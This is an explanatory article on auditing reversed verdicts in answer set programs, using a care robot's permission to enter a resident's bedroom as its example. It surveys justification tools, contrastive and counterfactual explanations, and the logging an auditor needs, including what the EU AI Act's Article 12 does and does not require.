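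Finally, the definition allows facts to be added but not removed. If the robot knows `private` and `emergency`, its permission is stable, but the permission ends if the system deletes `emergency`. Knowing `-private` also doesn't protect the permission once the resident closes the door, because the system must then replace `-private` with `private`. In Katsuno and Mendelzon's terms, a stable verdict survives revision (new information) but may not survive update (a changed situation).

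This limitation matters less for fraud complaints than for a care robot, because most of the facts in a complaint concern past events. But some facts change with time. The police require people to wait at least five days after the promised delivery date before reporting fraud. Someone who asks on the third day may receive a stable verdict that the complaint is not acceptable, and a different verdict two days later. If every fact could be removed as well as added, a verdict would be stable only if it were the same for all possible fact bases, and none of the care robot's verdicts on entering the bedroom would meet that condition.

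## How can a reversed verdict be explained to an auditor?

Few of the care robot's verdicts are stable, so some will reverse, and somebody will have to explain why. Suppose an auditor finds that the program returned "permitted" for a bedroom at 14:00 and "forbidden" at 14:05, and asks why. Printing the derivation of the second verdict shows why the robot had to stay out at 14:05, which is that the room is private and no emergency was on record. The auditor also needs to know what was different at 14:00, and whether the resident, the staff or the programmers caused the change.

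### What a justification contains

A solver finds answer sets by guessing and checking. Fandinno and Schulz (2018) note in *Answering the "why" in Answer Set Programming* that the natural explanation for an answer set is therefore just that it meets the requirements for being one. Researchers developed justifications to give people a more useful explanation, which traces a conclusion back through the rules and facts that support it.

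Pontelli, Son and Elkhatib (2008), in *Justifications for Logic Programs under Answer Set Semantics*, draw a justification as a graph. It marks each atom as true (+) or false (-) and links it to the atoms that account for this:

- An atom is true because all the conditions of some rule for it hold.
- An atom is false because at least one condition fails in every rule for it.

For the care robot, the two justifications are:

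```
14:00   permitted(enter) +
          forbidden(enter) -
            private -         (no fact or rule gives it)

14:05   forbidden(enter) +
          private +           (fact)
          emergency -         (no fact or rule gives it)
```

Loops in a program can make an explanation circular. With the rules `e :- not f.` and `f :- not e.`, e holds because f is absent, and f is absent because e holds. To avoid this, the graph stops at f and labels it an assumption, an atom that the justification does not try to explain. The care robot's program has no loops, so it needs no assumptions.

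### Explaining a permission by what is absent

The two principles make prohibitions much easier to justify than weak permissions. Justifying a prohibition takes one rule that applies, while justifying a weak permission takes a failed condition in every rule that could have led to a prohibition. If the care home had 200 rules against entering, the justification for 14:05 would still be three lines long, but the one for 14:00 would list up to 200 failed conditions. This follows from the definition of weak permission, so the programs that Gupta and colleagues describe have the same problem.

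A verdict may also have many justifications. If ten rules could forbid entry and two conditions fail in each, there are up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to pick one failed condition per rule. All of them are correct, and it isn't obvious which one the auditor wants.

Software tools deal with this in different ways. s(CASP) starts from a query and works backwards through the rules, and it prints absences as well as facts. In the style of the sample output that Eiter, Geibinger and Saribatur (2026), in *An XAI View on Explainable ASP*, reproduce (ASP stands for answer set programming), its explanation for 14:00 would look roughly like this:

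```
'permitted' holds (for enter), because
    there is no evidence that 'forbidden' holds (for enter), because
        there is no evidence that 'private' holds.
```

"There is no evidence that" is a good translation of `not` because it doesn't imply that anybody checked. According to *Justifications for Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming* (2020), users of s(CASP) can also choose which conditions appear in the explanation. This shortens the explanation, but whoever chooses the conditions has to guess in advance which missing fact an auditor will ask about.

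Another tool, xclingo, leaves absences out of its explanations because it treats `not p` as the absence of a cause, according to *A System for Explainable Answer Set Programming* (2020). That suits the verdict at 14:05, which xclingo would trace to `private` without mentioning emergencies that never happened. For the permission at 14:00, though, it would print `permitted(enter)` with no reason underneath. Programmers can attach a message in ordinary language to each rule, and a message such as "no prohibition was on record" would at least keep a reader from mistaking the permission for an authorisation.

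A third tool, xASP2, explains false atoms as well as true ones. *Explanations for Answer Set Programming* (2023) describes how it minimizes the number of assumptions. It first computes the well-founded semantics and treats any atom that is false there as needing no further explanation. In a stratified program this covers every false atom, so the explanation for 14:00 can stop at "`forbidden(enter)` is false". The auditor then gets one line instead of 200, but doesn't learn that privacy was involved.

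Why-not provenance, which Fandinno and Schulz also review, describes the changes to a program that would make an atom true or false. For the care robot, the explanation would be that the permission stands unless someone adds `private` without `emergency`. An auditor would find that more useful than a list of what is absent, but this explanation also gets longer as prohibitions are added.

### Do shorter explanations help people?

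Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026), in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, tested two ways of shortening explanations. Clustering merges details that lead to the same result. If a fall alarm and a call button both count as an emergency, the explanation mentions "fall alarm or call button". Removal deletes details that never affect the result. In both cases, the simplified program must give the same results as the original, apart from the merged or removed details, for every fact base in a chosen set.

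The choice of that set matters in an audit. Suppose that the program derives `private` from a closed door only if the door sensor is working, and that the sensor worked in every fact base in the set. Removal can then delete the sensor condition. If the sensor later fails and the robot walks in on a resident, the explanation will not mention the sensor, which is the detail the auditor needs.

In the experiment, 99 people recruited online learned rules about invented properties of flowers, mushrooms and cacti. For each kind, they saw two examples with explanations and then classified six new ones without any. One group saw full explanations, and the others saw explanations shortened by clustering, removal or both.

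| Compared with full explanations | Accuracy | Answer time |
|---|---|---|
| clustering | higher | no significant difference |
| removal | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| both | higher | shorter |

Shortening the explanations did not significantly affect people's confidence or how useful they found the explanations. The evidence is fairly weak, because three of the four groups had fewer than 20 members and the overall effect on accuracy only just reached significance (p = 0.049).

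Participants in the experiment also never had to understand a conclusion that rested on missing information, which is the problem that weak permissions raise. Saribatur and colleagues generated their explanations with xclingo, which doesn't explain `not`, so they wrote the one negative condition in their cactus program with explicit negation. Participants were right about 82 percent of the examples that had the property and 70 percent of those that lacked it. This suggests that people find it harder to see when a conclusion does not follow, which is what auditors have to see whenever a permission is withdrawn.

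### Why forbidden rather than permitted?

People who ask "why?" often mean "why this rather than that?" Mallinger (2025), in *Towards Implementing Contrastive Explanations for Answer-Set Programs*, gives the example of a program that classifies a bird as a crow when the user expected a magpie. A useful explanation is that the bird's wings are dark, whereas a magpie's are white. The user doesn't need to hear that it has feathers and a beak, since magpies have them too.

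Mallinger built a tool for a definition of contrastive explanation that Eiter, Geibinger and Oetsch published in 2023. It works like this:

1. The user names the actual conclusion and the expected one, marks the rules and facts that must not change, and lists facts that the computer may assume.
2. The computer looks for an altered program with an answer set that contains the expected conclusion but not the actual one. The altered program may not drop any rule or fact that it could have kept.
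3. The computer finds a minimal set of rules and facts that yields the actual conclusion in the original program, and another that yields the expected conclusion in the altered one.
4. It deletes whatever the two sets share and whatever the user marked as fixed. It reports what is left of each set, along with anything it had to drop in step 2.

For the care robot at 14:05, the actual conclusion is `forbidden(enter)`, the expected one is `permitted(enter)`, and the three rules are fixed. If the computer may not assume any facts, it has to remove `private`. Its output shows the auditor that `private` led to the prohibition and that permitting entry would require removing it.

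The result is worse if the computer is allowed to assume `emergency`. It can then obtain the permission without dropping anything, so it must keep `private` and assume an emergency that never took place. The report omits this assumption because step 3 uses the reduct, in which `permitted(enter)` has no conditions left and its rule is enough on its own. An auditor would have to read the altered program to find the assumption. Here again, the tool has trouble explaining a weak permission.

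Mallinger measured how long the tool took to produce one explanation:

| Problem | Small instance | Large instance |
|---|---|---|
| placing queens on a chessboard | 0.04 s (4 queens) | 27 s (31 queens) |
| Sudoku | 0.1 s (4 × 4 grid) | 306 s (25 × 25 grid) |
| colouring a graph with five colours | 0.3 s (10 nodes) | 167 to 1,799 s (125 nodes) |

These times exclude the time spent replacing the variables in the rules with actual objects. The tool has to do this inefficiently, because standard software discards rules that can't affect the answer set, and the altered program may need them. Mallinger also demonstrated the interface on the crow example and a colouring problem, but did not test it with users.

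Other researchers have defined contrastive explanations for related systems. *Contrastive Explanations for Argumentation-Based Conclusions* (2021) uses the example of a suspicious web shop to show that explaining one specific contrast is shorter than listing every reason to distrust the shop. *Why this and not that?* (2025) applies an answer-set implementation to decision trees learned from three real-world datasets.

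All these methods do more than the auditor's question requires, because they have to construct a situation in which the other verdict would hold. A program that returned "permitted" already existed at 14:00, so explaining the reversal only requires finding what changed.

### Which changes were responsible?

Several things may have changed between 14:00 and 14:05, and some of them may not have contributed to the new verdict. An auditor can test whether a particular event mattered by asking what would have happened without it. Pereira and Saptawijaya, in *Agent Morality via Counterfactuals in Logic Programming*, evaluate such questions in three steps that they adapt from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In their example, lightning strikes a dry forest and a fire breaks out, and the question is whether there would have been a fire without the lightning.

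1. Abduction: find background facts that explain the observations. Either there was a storm, or there was a storm and somebody also had a barbecue.
2. Action: set "lightning" to false and leave the background facts as they are. The program keeps its rules for lightning, but an extra condition switches them off.
3. Prediction: derive the consequences under the well-founded semantics.

The forest would not have burned if there was only a storm, but it would have burned anyway if there was also a barbecue, so the answer depends on the explanation chosen in step 1. An auditor with a complete log can skip that step because the log records the background facts. Pereira and Saptawijaya applied this method to standard moral dilemmas and compared the results with the philosophical literature, but they did not test whether it helps people understand a decision.

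Kampik, Čyras and Ruiz Alarcón (2025), in *Change in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation*, address the auditor's question directly: why does a system now conclude B and no longer A? They study networks of arguments that have numerical strengths and support or attack one another. After an update, one option may overtake another, as when an agent that meant to sell decides to buy. They define three kinds of explanation, each a set of changes:

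- A set is sufficient if making only these changes would have reversed the ranking.
- It is counterfactual if it is sufficient and undoing it, while keeping all the other changes, would restore the old ranking.
- It is necessary if it is sufficient and no selection from the other changes would have reversed the ranking.

In each case, the smallest such sets are the most informative. Kampik and colleagues tested their software on random networks of 5 to 100 arguments, in which about a fifth of the arguments changed. Most explanations were quick, and the slowest took about 12.5 seconds. They did not evaluate the method in a real application because they considered applications of these networks too new.

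Their definitions carry over to logic programs, because they only require someone to apply some of the changes and derive the verdict again.

### The audit, step by step

Suppose the care robot's fact base was empty at 14:00 and the log contains three changes by 14:05:

| Change | True or in force since | Reached the system |
|---|---|---|
| `responder_present` added | 14:02 | 14:02 |
| rule `forbidden(enter) :- quarantine.` added | 14:03 | 14:03 |
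| `private` added | 13:30 | 14:05 |

The auditor can begin by comparing the two derivations. The permission at 14:00 rested on the absence of `private`. The prohibition at 14:05 rested on the presence of `private` and the absence of `emergency`. Since `emergency` was absent from both fact bases, `private` is the only input that changed. Even if the permission had rested on 200 absences, the auditor would only have to look at the ones that ended between 14:00 and 14:05.

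The auditor then confirms the result by running the program with all eight combinations of the three changes. The four that include `private` return "forbidden", and the other four return "permitted". Adding `private` is therefore enough by itself to reverse the verdict, and undoing it would restore the permission. When there are more changes, the auditor should try the smallest sets first and ignore any change that has no path to the verdict, such as `responder_present`. Kampik and colleagues' software narrows its search in much the same way.

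The second step may look superfluous here, but a justification can follow one rule and leave out another that also applies. Suppose that `quarantine` had become true and reached the system at 14:04. The new rule would then forbid entry as well, although a derivation through the privacy rule wouldn't mention it. Trying the combinations reveals both reasons:

| Kind of explanation | Smallest sets of changes |
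|---|---|
| sufficient | `private`; or `quarantine` with the new rule |
| counterfactual | `private` with `quarantine`; or `private` with the new rule |

In this case, removing the privacy record alone would not restore the permission. If the home blamed the nurse's late entry for the reversal, the nurse could fairly reply that the robot would have had to stay out at 14:05 anyway.

The auditor still has to classify the reversal as late knowledge, a changed world or a changed rule. They can do this by moving from 14:00 to 14:05 in stages and noting where the verdict changes. The table compares the original log with two other possible histories. In one, the resident asks for privacy only at 14:05. In the other, nobody asks for privacy, but `quarantine` has been in the fact base since the morning, and the rule that uses it arrives at 14:03.

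| What the auditor runs | Request at 13:30, recorded at 14:05 | Request at 14:05 | New quarantine rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| old rules, facts about 14:00 as known at 14:00 | permitted | permitted | permitted |
| old rules, facts about 14:00 as known at 14:05 | forbidden | permitted | permitted |
| old rules, facts about 14:05 as known at 14:05 | forbidden | forbidden | permitted |
| new rules, facts about 14:05 as known at 14:05 | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
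| Classification | late knowledge | changed world | changed rule |

In the original log, the system permitted the visit at 14:00 because it had no record that the room was private. The resident had asked for privacy at 13:30, but a nurse did not enter the request until 14:05. If the request had been entered by 14:00, the program would have forbidden the visit. The new quarantine rule did not contribute to the reversal.

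The classification is less clear when a reversal needs two changes of different kinds. Suppose the quarantine and the rule about it are both new, and nobody has asked for privacy. The table's order of stages gives "changed rule", but changing the rules before the facts would give "changed world". In such a case, the auditor should report both changes instead of choosing a label.

None of this works if the later program has no answer set, as happened when there was both a quarantine and an emergency, because there is then no verdict to justify. Eiter and colleagues describe debugging tools that look for a minimal set of rules that can't all hold together. For the care robot, this set consists of the facts `emergency` and `quarantine`, the two rules that derive the obligation and the prohibition from them, and the constraint against having both. Removing any one of the five would give the program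 an answer set again. Eiter and colleagues consider it unclear how to present such a set to a non-expert. In early experiments, researchers have used a language model to put such sets into ordinary language. An auditor who gets such an explanation should also get the rules, to check the explanation against them.

### What the log has to contain

Each part of the audit depends on information that the system must have saved at the time:

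| The log must contain | Otherwise the auditor cannot |
|---|---|
| every version of the program, with the times when it was in force | rule out a changed rule |
| when each fact began and ceased to hold | tell which facts were true at 14:00 |
| when each fact reached the system, and from where | tell late knowledge from a changed world |
| whether a deleted fact had ended or was a mistake | tell whether there was ever an emergency |
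| the semantics, and how the software treats several answer sets or none | reproduce the verdict from the same facts |
| the default for acts on which the rules are silent | tell a permission from a gap in the rules |
| the time of each verdict and of each act | tell which verdict the robot acted on |

Anyone with the program and the facts can reproduce the derivations, and can ask for a different kind of explanation if the first one doesn't help, so the system doesn't need to save them. The log can store a starting copy of the fact base and a list of changes instead of a full copy for every verdict. But it has to include reports that the running system ignored, such as an all-clear that came too late for the event calculus's window. The log is sensitive because it records when each resident wanted to be alone.

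Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act doesn't require a log to record both when a fact became true and when it reached the system. It requires high-risk AI systems to be capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime, to help people identify risks and monitor the systems' operation. It lists specific entries only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. Other articles require companies to keep the logs for at least six months. The act originally applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. A care home could comply with Article 12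 and still be unable to tell whether a verdict changed because the system received an existing fact late or because the situation itself changed.

### Why was the fact missing?

Even a complete log and a correct derivation leave some of the auditor's questions unanswered. The derivation for 14:00 shows that `private` was absent, but not why. The nurse may have been busy, the tablet may have been offline, or the home may never have told its staff to record such requests promptly. A log of the tablet's regular signals could show whether it was connected, but if it was, only the nurse can say what happened.

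The time 13:30 is also just an entry that somebody made. If the nurse typed it from memory at 14:05, the request may have come at 13:50, which wouldn't change the verdict for 14:00, or at 14:02, which would. The auditor can run the program with other times to see how much the verdict depends on the entry, but the program can't determine which time is right.
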